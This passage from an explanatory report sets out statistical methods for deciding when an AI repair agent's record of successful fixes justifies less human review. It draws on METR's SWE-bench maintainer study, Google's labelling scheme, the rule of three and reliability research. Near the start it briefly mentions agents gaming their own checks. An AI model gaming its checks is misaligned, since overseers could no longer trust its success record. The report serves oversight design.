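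In other cases, the harm comes after the check. If the disk-cleanup agent deletes a file that the accounting program reads once a quarter, the deletion passes verification because every service is still working that day. These errors can all happen without the agent trying to game its checks, which is a separate danger.

Software developers have the best data on how often passing fixes are wrong, because they can compare automated test results with the judgement of people who know the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues whose solutions are checked by automated tests, and 265 of the patches had passed. The maintainers did not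 know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

To check how consistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore scored the AI patches relative to that figure, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge. On average, the models' scores from the maintainers were 24 percentage points below their scores from the tests.

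Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which makes software harder to maintain without necessarily causing a failure. The study therefore doesn't show that half of all verified fixes do harm. The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, as human developers normally can, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated tools. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and METR says that later models might do better. For repair agents too, a pass rate can differ widely from an expert's verdict, so a company should measure the difference for its own checks.

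Checks can also reject correct fixes, so an agent's record can contain false failures as well as false successes. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI warns that the tests in a pull request are often too strict, because the developer wrote them to validate one particular change and they can reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for such cases among patches that had failed the tests and found one in 27 issues.

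Who writes the check also matters. An agent that misunderstands a fault may look for the wrong sign of recovery when it verifies its own repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require the AI agent that writes code at Google to be strictly separate from the one that defines the tests or reviews the output, so that the two don't share a mistaken assumption.

### Observed and true precision

An agent's precision is the share of its chosen fixes that were right. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google distinguish observed precision, which is calculated from the evaluation's labels, from true precision, the share that really were right. If the labels contain errors, the two differ. The engineers call this difference an "accuracy gap" and treat it as something to measure.

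Google sorts its labels into three grades. Simple automatic rules produce Bronze labels, and human experts verify Gold ones. A program also produces Silver labels, but engineers use the Gold data to estimate how reliable the program is and set a minimum quality. Silver labels let Google evaluate an agent on more incidents than experts can examine. An agent may act without approval only after sustained, statistically significant success against the Gold data.

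The experts' incidents come from stratified sampling, which means dividing the cases into groups and drawing some from each. Suppose the disk-cleanup agent's 980 deletions are again 950 temporary files and 30 database backups, and an expert has time to re-examine 50. If she picks them at random, she has about a one-in-five chance of seeing no backups. So she takes 30 temporary files and 20 backups instead. She finds no errors among the temporary files, but two of the backups were the only copy of something a team needed.

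The observed precision was 100%. Two errors in the sample of 20 suggest that about 10% of the backup deletions were wrong, or three of the 30. That would make the estimated precision across all 980 deletions about 99.7%. This figure combines an estimate of 100% for temporary files with one of 90% for backups, so the company should not use it to justify promoting the agent for backups. Both estimates are rough because the samples are small.

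Google collects many of its Golden labels during ordinary work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests which actions resolved it, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Papapanagiotou and colleagues chose this method to prevent fatigue among the people who label the data. But accepting a suggestion is another approval, and engineers at the end of a long incident may click through it as people do with permission prompts. The paper gives no figures for how often the engineers' answers are correct.

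The scoring against these labels is deliberately strict. A proposed fix counts as correct only if it matches the Golden answer in every detail, including the program and version, so a vague recommendation to "roll back" gets no credit. This makes inflated results less likely, but it also counts a different fix as an error even if it would have worked.

### Testing the reviewers and the checks

Companies can estimate the reviewers' catch rate by adding deliberately faulty proposals to the normal queue. The system records whether the reviewer catches each one and blocks the action if the reviewer approves it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends such tests for any agent whose safety depends on human approval, and Weber and Taneja suggest running them periodically. Anthropic's experiment shows that the method works with more than a thousand people.

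If the disk-cleanup company plants 50 harmful proposals over several months and reviewers catch 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The 20 genuine rejections would then imply that the trial included between 22 and 30 harmful proposals and that reviewers approved between 2 and 10 of them, which gives the company a reason to look for those. The company must keep the planted proposals out of the agent's record and make them as hard to spot as the agent's real mistakes, since reviewers who stop an order to erase a whole server may still approve the deletion of a file that one quarterly job needs.

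Planted mistakes might also keep reviewers alert. In the flight simulation, people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied, and occasional bad proposals would add some variation. This effect would need measuring, though, because reviewers who suspect a test may also start rejecting harmless proposals.

Routine data can show when such a test is overdue. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists the time reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen shows them which resource the action affects and how. An approval given two seconds after the proposal appeared is weak evidence that the agent's fix was right. A slow approval is only slightly better evidence, because the reviewer may have been away from the screen.

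A second review of past decisions can find mistakes that the company did not plant. The second reviewer should see approved and rejected proposals mixed together, without knowing which is which, so that the first decision does not influence the second. The mixture should also include fixes known to be good, because reviewers sometimes reject those too. In METR's study, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted, so some disagreement is normal and does not show that the first reviewer was careless.

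If two people review the same proposals independently, the overlap between their rejections gives another way to estimate how many harmful proposals both missed. Suppose a second reviewer examines all 1,000 proposals and rejects 18, including 15 of the 20 that the first reviewer rejected. She caught 75% of the first reviewer's rejections. If she catches the same share of all harmful proposals, her 18 rejections imply 24 in total. Together the two reviewers found 23, so about one remains undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching, marking and recapturing animals. The method fails if both reviewers overlook the same kind of file, because the calculation leaves out mistakes that neither can recognise.

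Some damage appears late, so the company has to check again after a delay that depends on the class of action. A day may be enough for a restarted server, but the check on a deleted file has to wait longer than the longest gap between reads of that file. Instead of erasing files immediately, the agent could move them to a holding area and log every attempt to open them. When the accounting program tried and failed to open its file at the end of the quarter, the company would learn of the harmful deletion from the log while somebody could still reverse it.

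A deletion does not count as a success until that interval has passed. If the disk-cleanup trial lasted six months, with its 980 deletions spread evenly, and the company waits three months before counting each one, only about 490 belong in the record when the trial ends.

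## How many successes are enough?

The three-month wait cuts the record from 980 successes to about 490. How much evidence the company loses depends on what a run of each length with no failures can rule out.

### The bound for a clean run

Let f be the failure rate and n the number of executed fixes. Each fix succeeds with probability 1 − f, so the chance that n independent fixes all succeed is (1 − f)^n. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 fixes without a failure, but only a 0.5% chance of completing 50. The 95% confidence bound is the failure rate at which luck would produce the observed clean run just 5% of the time:

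(1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For runs longer than about 30, the result is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors call this shortcut the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had caused no deaths or complications. The paper applied the rule to published series of operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

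| Fixes without a failure | Exact 95% bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 490 | 0.61% | 0.61% |
| 980 | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Waiting three months therefore doubles the bound, from 0.31% to 0.61%. Both figures cover only deletions that a reviewer approved first, so a case for dropping review must instead be based on a run of error-free proposals.

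A short run of successes can tempt an organisation to relax its checks long before it has enough data to justify doing so. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) describes a request from an airline customer. Only 2.5% of its fleet had reached the ten-year corrosion inspection, and all of those aircraft had passed. Scholz suspected that the airline wanted to inspect less often because each inspection requires stripping out the plane's interior. In a fleet of 200, 2.5% would be five aircraft, and five passes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

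### What "95% confidence" means

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) defines 95% confidence in an upper bound on the failure rate to mean that, if the rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

Suppose a company tests 100 agents, of which 90 fail on 15% of their fixes and 10 never fail. After 20 fixes each, all ten good agents have a clean run, and so do three or four of the bad ones. The bound for 20 successes is 13.9%, yet about a quarter of the agents with a clean run fail more often than that. The formula does not account for the fact that most of the agents were bad to begin with.

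The bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. As Eypasch and colleagues point out, a small series has a higher bound than a large one, but not necessarily a higher true risk. An agent with 20 fixes and no failures may be as reliable as one with 980 fixes and no failures.

### When the record contains a failure

With one failure in n fixes, the bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing one failure or none is 5%:

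(1 − f)^n + n × f × (1 − f)^(n−1) = 0.05.

The solution is about 4.7/n. If one of the 980 deletions had done harm, the bound would be 0.48% instead of 0.31%, and the agent would need about 570 more harmless deletions to bring it back to 0.31%. Some tables give larger numbers. For example, McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* has limits that correspond to 3.7/n for no failures and 5.6/n for one, because it divides the 5% between an upper and a lower limit.

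After a failure, developers may want to correct the fault and start counting again from zero. Earlier work cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the correction changed nothing. Suppose the disk-cleanup agent does harm on its 100th deletion, a developer corrects its instructions, and 980 clean deletions follow. The restarted count gives a bound of 0.31%, while the full record of one failure in 1,080 gives 0.44%. The lower figure may be right if the correction worked, but restarting the count also rewards a company that makes an ineffective change and then has a lucky run.

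### What a clean run predicts

A company deciding whether to drop review may care more about the chance that the next batch of fixes goes well than about the failure rate. It can estimate that chance with Bayesian statistics if it first states how likely it considered each failure rate before the trial. These starting beliefs are called a prior. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

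Under that prior, the average value of (1 − f)^n over all failure rates is 1/(n + 1), which is the chance of n successes in a row before anyone has seen any evidence. The chance of n + m successes in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m fixes all succeed, given that the first n did:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With m = 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession. After 980 clean deletions, the next 100 have a 91% chance of all succeeding, but the next 980 have only a 50% chance. Those 980 have a 25% chance of exactly one failure, a 12.5% chance of two and a 12.5% chance of three or more. In general, a clean run has about a 50% chance of being followed by another of equal length. *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* (Iwasaki and Yoshida, 2005) similarly explains the rule of three as meaning that, after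 no events among n patients, three events among another n are quite possible.

The same record can justify confidence about a short run of future requests but not a long one. In Salako and Muhammad's example, software that has handled 4,602 requests without failure has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure, but only an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000. With one failure on its record, the software would need 9,229 past requests, about twice as many, to have the same 99% chance of handling the next 46.

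#### How much the prior matters

The uniform prior gives half its weight to failure rates above 50%, which nobody would expect of an agent that has reached a trial on live servers, so it is less neutral than it seems. The choice of prior would hardly matter if the data contained plenty of failures, but it matters a great deal after a clean run, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. For the 980 deletions, the uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.31%. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" choice, gives the same probability for a rate below 0.20%.

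Real prior knowledge can change the result much more. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new dye for X-ray imaging that had caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. When they started from the belief that the new dye was probably about as risky as the old one, they calculated an upper limit of 0.11%. A company could use an earlier repair agent's record in the same way, but the result would depend on how similar the two agents are, which can't be determined from the new agent's unbroken run of successes.

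Salako and Muhammad take a more cautious approach. Their assessor states only a few probabilities, such as the chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. To reach 99% for the next 46 requests, the software needs between 39,000 and 47,000 requests without failure, compared with 4,602 under the uniform prior. The choice of prior changes the requirement roughly tenfold, which is a good reason to publish the prior along with the result.

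### Enough for which decision?

The formula for the bound also works in reverse. If a company knows the highest rate it can tolerate, the number of clean trials it needs is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses this kind of calculation to plan small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients who receive a certain chemotherapy drug suffer permanent hearing loss. If researchers add a protective treatment and seven patients in a row keep their hearing, they can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%.

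For automated fixes, the cost of review can determine the tolerable value of f, the rate of harmful proposals. Suppose again that a review costs $10, delay costs nothing and reviewers catch every harmful proposal.

| What a harmful deletion costs | Rate at which review breaks even | Clean proposals needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 20% | 14 |
| $2,000 | 0.5% | 598 |
| $5,000 | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| $100,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

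Depending on the row, 14 successes can be enough or 1,000 can be far too few. At 1,000 proposals every six months, meeting the last row's requirement would take about 15 years, so a clean record is weak evidence about rare, severe failures. The disk-cleanup agent made 20 harmful proposals but still qualifies for the first row, though only that row, because the top of its 95% interval, 3.1%, is well below 20%.

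The table is deliberately cautious, and Winkler and colleagues warn that this kind of caution can backfire. One of them had a newborn daughter, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. When they used the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%, compared with 5.3% when they used their average estimate of the rate. The "conservative" limit therefore made the illness look less likely. They recommend using the whole range of plausible rates and choosing the summary that suits the decision.

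The average harmful-proposal rate is the right figure for comparing expected costs. Under a uniform prior, it is 1/(n + 2) after n clean proposals, about a third of the bound. For a deletion that would cost $5,000, the average falls to the break-even rate after roughly 500 clean proposals, while the bound takes 1,497. A company that would quickly notice and reverse a mistaken promotion could reasonably act on the smaller number. The larger number is safer if the harm might go unnoticed for months.

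### Three assumptions behind the numbers

All these calculations assume that the fixes are independent, that the failure rate is constant and that somebody notices every failure. Zhao and colleagues make the first two assumptions for self-driving cars, as an approximation that suits a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions. They note that manufacturers usually keep updating their vehicles during road tests. Companies also keep updating their AI agents.

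Fixes are not independent if one mistake can affect many of them. Suppose the disk-cleanup agent made its 980 deletions in ten nightly batches of 98, choosing the files for each batch with a single search. A wrong search would spoil the whole batch, so the company has seen only ten clean trials. The bound on the chance that a batch goes wrong is 26%. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the conclusions.

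A constant rate means that the agent, the servers and the mix of files stay the same. If the company replaced the agent's model after 700 deletions, only the last 280 are direct evidence about the current agent, and they give a bound of 1.1%.

When a trial reports no harm, the guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for it. If verification detects only half of all harmful deletions, the bound doubles to 0.61%, and if it detects a fifth, the bound is 1.5%.

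### Why short streaks mislead

A promotion rule might require 50 successful fixes in a row, and AWS guidance also uses a window of 50 actions. An agent that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding on all of its first 50 fixes, since 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36. If the company promotes the agent after any 50 consecutive successes, the agent will eventually qualify.

To find out how soon, let s be the success rate and E(k) the average number of actions before the first streak of k successes. The agent needs E(k − 1) actions on average to reach a streak of k − 1, and then takes one more. With probability s that action completes the streak, and otherwise the agent starts again from nothing. This gives E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1) / s, and for a streak of 50 the solution is

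(s^−50 − 1) / (1 − s).

With s = 0.98, the average is about 87 actions. A perfect agent would need 50.

| Failure rate | Chance that the first 50 fixes all succeed | Average number of actions before a streak of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 65 |
| 2% | 36% | 87 |
| 5% | 8% | 240 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1,930 |

Over a long trial, a rule that requires 50 successes in a row hardly distinguishes good agents from mediocre ones. A thousand actions contain 20 separate blocks of 50, and an agent that fails 2% of the time has more than a 99.98% chance of completing at least one of them without a failure. The 5.8% bound on the failure rate after 50 successes is valid only if the company decided in advance which 50 fixes to count, not if it chose the streak because it had no failures.

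The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets a company assess the record after every fix. It compares two failure rates chosen beforehand, such as an acceptable 0.5% and an unacceptable 2%. The test tracks the probability of the record so far under the acceptable rate, divided by its probability under the unacceptable rate. Each success multiplies this ratio by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and each failure divides it by four. If the company wants at most about a 5% chance of promoting an unacceptable agent and the same limit for rejecting an acceptable one, it promotes the agent when the ratio reaches 19 and stops the trial when it falls to 1/19. An agent with no failures passes after 194 fixes, and each failure along the way adds about 91 to that number. Three failures within the first 80 or so fixes end the trial.

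Newer tests remain valid whenever the company stops, whatever its reason, even if it continues past the point where it had planned to stop. They work like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is 2% or more. The company starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies it by the same factors as in Wald's test. If the claim is true, the bet does not make money on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. Reaching $20 takes 198 clean fixes, 49 more than the 149 needed for a single test of fixed length, because the company can check the results at any time. Under both methods, a failure stays in the calculation, whereas a streak rule no longer counts it once the next streak begins.

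### How broad should an action class be?

The bound also depends on which fixes the company counts together. If 950 of the 980 deletions were of temporary files and 30 were of database backups, the bound is 0.31% for the whole class but 9.5% for the backups alone. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to age and sex groups in the same way, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

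PagerDuty has one of the most detailed published schemes for sorting changes. Its engineers analysed a few thousand pull requests from the previous six months and derived ten categories of work, ranging from low-risk documentation and configuration changes to high-risk new features and database restructuring. They then split each category into five impact tiers, giving the fifty groups, because changes of the same kind can differ in how much they affect and how easy they are to undo. A language model assigns each change to a group, and the engineers check its choices against human labels, since a misfiled change would count towards the wrong record.

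A group becomes eligible for automatic approval once it has enough examples and its approval rate stays above the group's threshold. PagerDuty does not publish how many examples are enough. If 1,000 fixes were spread evenly over the fifty groups, each would have 20, and even a group with no failures would have an upper bound of 13.9% on its failure rate. To lower the bound to 1% in every group, the company would need 299 successful fixes in a row in each, or almost 15,000 in total.

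A small group of fixes can also have a clean record by luck. If the failure rate were 2% in all fifty groups, about 33 of them would have no failures after 20 fixes each. A company that gave the agent more autonomy in those 33 groups would be choosing them by chance.

Broad classes avoid this problem but can hide a small number of dangerous fixes. Suppose 98% of the fixes in a class are configuration changes that fail once in 1,000 times, and 2% are database restructurings that fail once in 20. The class as a whole fails about 0.2% of the time, which may be low enough for promotion, but the restructurings fail at 25 times that rate. PagerDuty allows one rule to cover several groups where that makes sense, so its engineers still have to judge which groups are alike.

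Partial pooling is a statistical compromise between the two. It estimates each group's failure rate from the group's own record and from the records of the other groups, and the group's own record counts for more as it grows. Suppose the average failure rate is 2%, and the groups resemble each other closely enough that this average deserves as much weight as 50 fixes with one failure. The estimate for a group is then

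(failures + 1) / (fixes + 50).

| Record of the group | Failure rate from its own record | Estimate with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 20 | 0% | 1.4% |
| 2 failures in 20 | 10% | 4.3% |
| 0 failures in 200 | 0% | 0.4% |

Pooling corrects for some of the luck in small groups. For a group with 20 clean fixes, it lowers the upper 95% limit on the failure rate from 13.9% to about 4.2%. This improvement depends on the assumption that the group is like the others. If database restructurings fail 10% of the time, they still have a 12% chance of 20 successes in a row, and partial pooling would then put their estimated failure rate at 1.4%. Pooling can't reveal that a group is unusual when the group's own record is too short to show it. Where engineers already expect one kind of work to be riskier, as PagerDuty's do, they should pool it only with work of similar risk or leave it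 out.

The company should also set the boundaries between classes before it looks at the results. If a backup deletion goes wrong, an engineer might move backups into their own class, which leaves "temporary files" with a spotless record. The split may be sensible because backups are different, but someone who redraws the classes after every failure can always produce a clean record, just as watching for long enough can always turn up a streak of 50. A separate class for backups is reasonable if the engineer can explain the difference without mentioning the failure. Fixes made after the split can then test whether the remaining class is as safe as its record suggests.

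## What can a clean record show when failures are rare and severe?

Suppose an agent works without review, and one in 10,000 of its fixes destroys something worth $10 million. The average loss is $1,000 per fix, a hundred times the cost of a $10 review. Yet the agent has about a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 fixes without a failure, since 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

An agent that rarely fails can produce the same clean run as one that never fails, so the run does little to tell them apart. If a company thinks an agent is equally likely to fail severely once in 10,000 fixes on average or never, 1,000 clean fixes lower the probability that the agent is dangerous only from 50% to 47.5%.

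### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when software began to control planes. The usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

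If a system has run without failure for some period, an observer with no other information can give it only about even odds of running that long again without failing. To have even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer would have to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must essentially believe, before the test begins, that the system will reach a million.

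Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year by asking how long a tester would have to wait to see a single failure. Their example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.

| Copies on test at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
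|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, and one failure is too few for a good estimate anyway.

Finding and repairing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

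In October 2025, a fault that needed unusual timing caused an outage at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon uses automatic software to maintain the internet addresses of DynamoDB, its database service. According to Amazon's account, one copy of a program fell far behind while a second copy applied a newer list of addresses. The late copy had checked before the delay that its list was the newest, so it overwrote the newer list with its old one. The second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the one now in use. DynamoDB's address in Northern Virginia pointed to nothing, and engineers had to repair it by hand. However many updates had finished on time, they could not have shown what would happen when one finished late. The same limit applies to an AI agent's record, though this software was conventional automation.

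### Starting from beliefs that one can defend

When a clean run provides so little information, the conclusion depends mostly on what people believed beforehand. Those beliefs can be badly wrong even after expensive checks. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give two examples in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022). The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

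Salako and Muhammad used conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. For example, she may be 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million, but unable to say how high it is if she is wrong.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini set out the simplest version in a later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024). Let g be the probability that a safety claim is right, a the claimed failure rate, and b the failure rate if the claim is wrong. The predicted failure rate for the next action is then

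g × a + (1 − g) × b.

In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is one in a billion, and assumes a rate of 1 in 1,000 if that claim is wrong. The predicted failure rate is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so claiming an even lower rate with the same confidence would barely lower the prediction.

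A clean run of n fixes reduces the doubt. The probability that the claim is wrong becomes

(1 − g)(1 − b)^n / [g(1 − a)^n + (1 − g)(1 − b)^n].

How quickly it falls depends on b. Suppose a company is 90% sure that its agent fails once in a million fixes. We can compare two possibilities for the remaining 10%.

| | If the claim is wrong, 1 in 100 fail | If the claim is wrong, 1 in 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
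| Predicted failure rate at the start | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
| Probability that the claim is wrong after 300 clean fixes | 0.5% | 9.7% |
| Predicted failure rate after 300 clean fixes | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 94,000 |
| Expected loss per fix at $10 million a failure, before and after | $10,000, then $550 | $109, then $106 |

In the left-hand column, 300 clean fixes are excellent evidence, because an agent that failed once in 100 would probably have failed by then. In the right-hand column they are almost worthless as evidence, and the company would need about 24,000 clean fixes to reduce its doubt from 10% to 1%. The agent on the right is the safer of the two both before and after the trial, but its record adds little to what the company already believed.

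Both values of b were guesses, and a cautious assessor would choose the least favourable one. Bishop and colleagues warn that this value changes as the record grows. A rate of 1 in 100 is a pessimistic assumption at the start, but after 1,000 clean fixes it is so implausible that it hardly affects the result, and a lower rate gives a less favourable prediction. Recalculating b for each length of record gives the following predictions for the same 90% belief.

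| Clean fixes | Least favourable rate if the claim is wrong | Predicted failure rate | Expected loss per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every fix fails | 1 in 10 | $1 million |
| 300 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 7,600 | $1,300 |
| 980 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 24,000 | $410 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 200,000 | $49 |

After n clean fixes, the least favourable failure rate is always close to one in n. An agent with a much higher rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate would do less damage in future. The prediction improves with experience, but after 10,000 clean fixes a $10 review would still pay for itself even if the reviewer caught only a quarter of the harmful proposals.

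These figures also depend on the 90% confidence level, which needs its own justification. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often earlier safety claims turned out to be wrong, and how badly. A company new to repair agents has few earlier claims to examine, so it may have trouble defending 90% confidence in a rate as low as one in a million.

### When further successes lower confidence

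All of these calculations treat the fixes as independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that a longer clean run can make an assessor less confident if she doubts this assumption. In their example, she is 75% sure that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to know whether it fails at most once in 10,000. Each success makes her more confident if she is certain that the demands are independent, but if she thinks successes might tend to follow one another, her confidence first rises and then falls.

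A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Before the trial, a company considers three kinds of agent:

- a good agent, which fails independently once in 100,000 fixes (75% probability)
- a bad agent, which fails independently once in 1,000 fixes (20%)
- an agent whose fixes all succeed or all fail together, with a chance of slightly more than 1 in 10,000 that they all fail (5%)

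| Clean fixes | Probability that the agent is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 5,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |

The first 5,000 successes practically rule out the bad agent. But a run of 300,000 successes is suspicious, because even the good agent has only a 5% chance of achieving it. The agent whose fixes either all succeed or all fail would almost certainly produce a clean run of any length.

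Salako and Zhao suggest that something like this might happen in practice because the test cases are unusually easy or because the check misses failures. If the disk-cleanup agent's verification never covers the accounting program, it will pass every time the agent deletes that program's files. They also find that in some cases a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one. The same problem explains this finding, since an isolated failure is evidence that the outcomes are not all tied together.

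In this example, a company with 980 clean fixes is still on the rising part of the curve, so it has no reason to disregard them. But its checks are also worth testing, because more successes of the same kind would not settle whether those checks work.

Salako and Zhao found an exception for systems that may have no faults at all. If an assessor is 70% sure that a reactor's shutdown system is free of faults, her confidence levels off during a long clean run rather than eventually falling. It levels off at 93% if she gives a 5% chance to successes being completely tied together. They consider this kind of initial belief reasonable only for simple software, not for the machine learning in a self-driving car. By the same reasoning, nobody should assume a language model has no faults, but a company might defend that belief about a ten-line program that blocks every deletion outside approved folders.

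### After a failure and a repair

When a test ends in a failure, the developers usually fix the fault and want to test again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, asked how long the second test should be. Their example was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The reactor's owner wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Under a uniform prior, that takes 4,602 demands without a failure. One proposal was to repeat the same test after a repair.

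Restarting the count after a failure would ignore that failure and could let a system pass by luck. Littlewood and Wright therefore count every demand from the beginning. One failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 6,635, so the number still needed after the failure depends on when it happened.

| Demand on which the software first failed | Clean demands required after the repair |
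|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 |

Repeating the original test provides too little testing if the software failed before the 2,033rd demand and more than necessary if it failed later. A second failure would raise the required total to 8,402 demands.

The rule assumes that the repair made nothing worse, though it does not count the repair as an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini consider this assumption unsafe for critical systems, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. For example, if a developer tells the disk-cleanup agent to leave the accounting folder alone, the agent may look for space in a more important one. Only a long run of successes after the change can give confidence that the repair did no such harm.

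The reactor's owner could tolerate failures because the demands came from a simulator. If each real failure costs $10 million, a company can use this method only in rehearsals, because even one real failure would cause the loss it wants to prevent.

### Widening exposure in stages

If a company had to prove a very low failure rate before using an agent, it could never start. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose that the company need only know that its agent will probably be safe until the next decision, rather than for ever. They call this "bootstrapping", because a small amount of confidence justifies a small amount of operation, which may then justify more.

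Let P be the initial confidence that the agent has no dangerous fault in an action class. If the agent does have one, its failure rate is some unknown f. After n clean fixes, the chance that the next m are clean as well is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^n].

The assessor uses the value of f that makes this chance smallest. The result then depends only on P and the ratio of m to n, so a company that wants 95% confidence in the next stage can work out how many more fixes its record supports. For an agent with 1,000 clean fixes, the requirements in Bishop and colleagues are as follows.

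| Further fixes, at 95% confidence of no failure | Initial confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 5,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 95% |

A clean record adds a lot of confidence when the next stage is short. A company that initially saw no more than an even chance that its agent was free of dangerous faults can be 95% confident that the next 200 fixes will go without a severe failure. To be that confident about the next 100,000 fixes, it must have been about 95% confident from the start that the agent had no such faults, so the record adds almost nothing.

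Bishop and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. A developer is 80% confident that its cars cause no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, a rate so low that it hardly matters in a short trial. If the developer wants a 90% chance of no accident in each stage, it can plan for three times as much driving as it has already completed. It tests one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. If there has been no accident, it has 13 car-months of experience and can plan for 39 more, or about 4.3 months with nine cars.

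The same calculation can set how quickly an agent gains autonomy. If the company is initially 92% sure that the agent has no fault that could cause a failure, 100 clean fixes support allowing another 500. If those also succeed, the total of 600 supports 3,000 more, and 3,600 supports another 18,000. The chance of a failure at any point in this programme is at most 8%, because that was the initial chance that such a fault existed.

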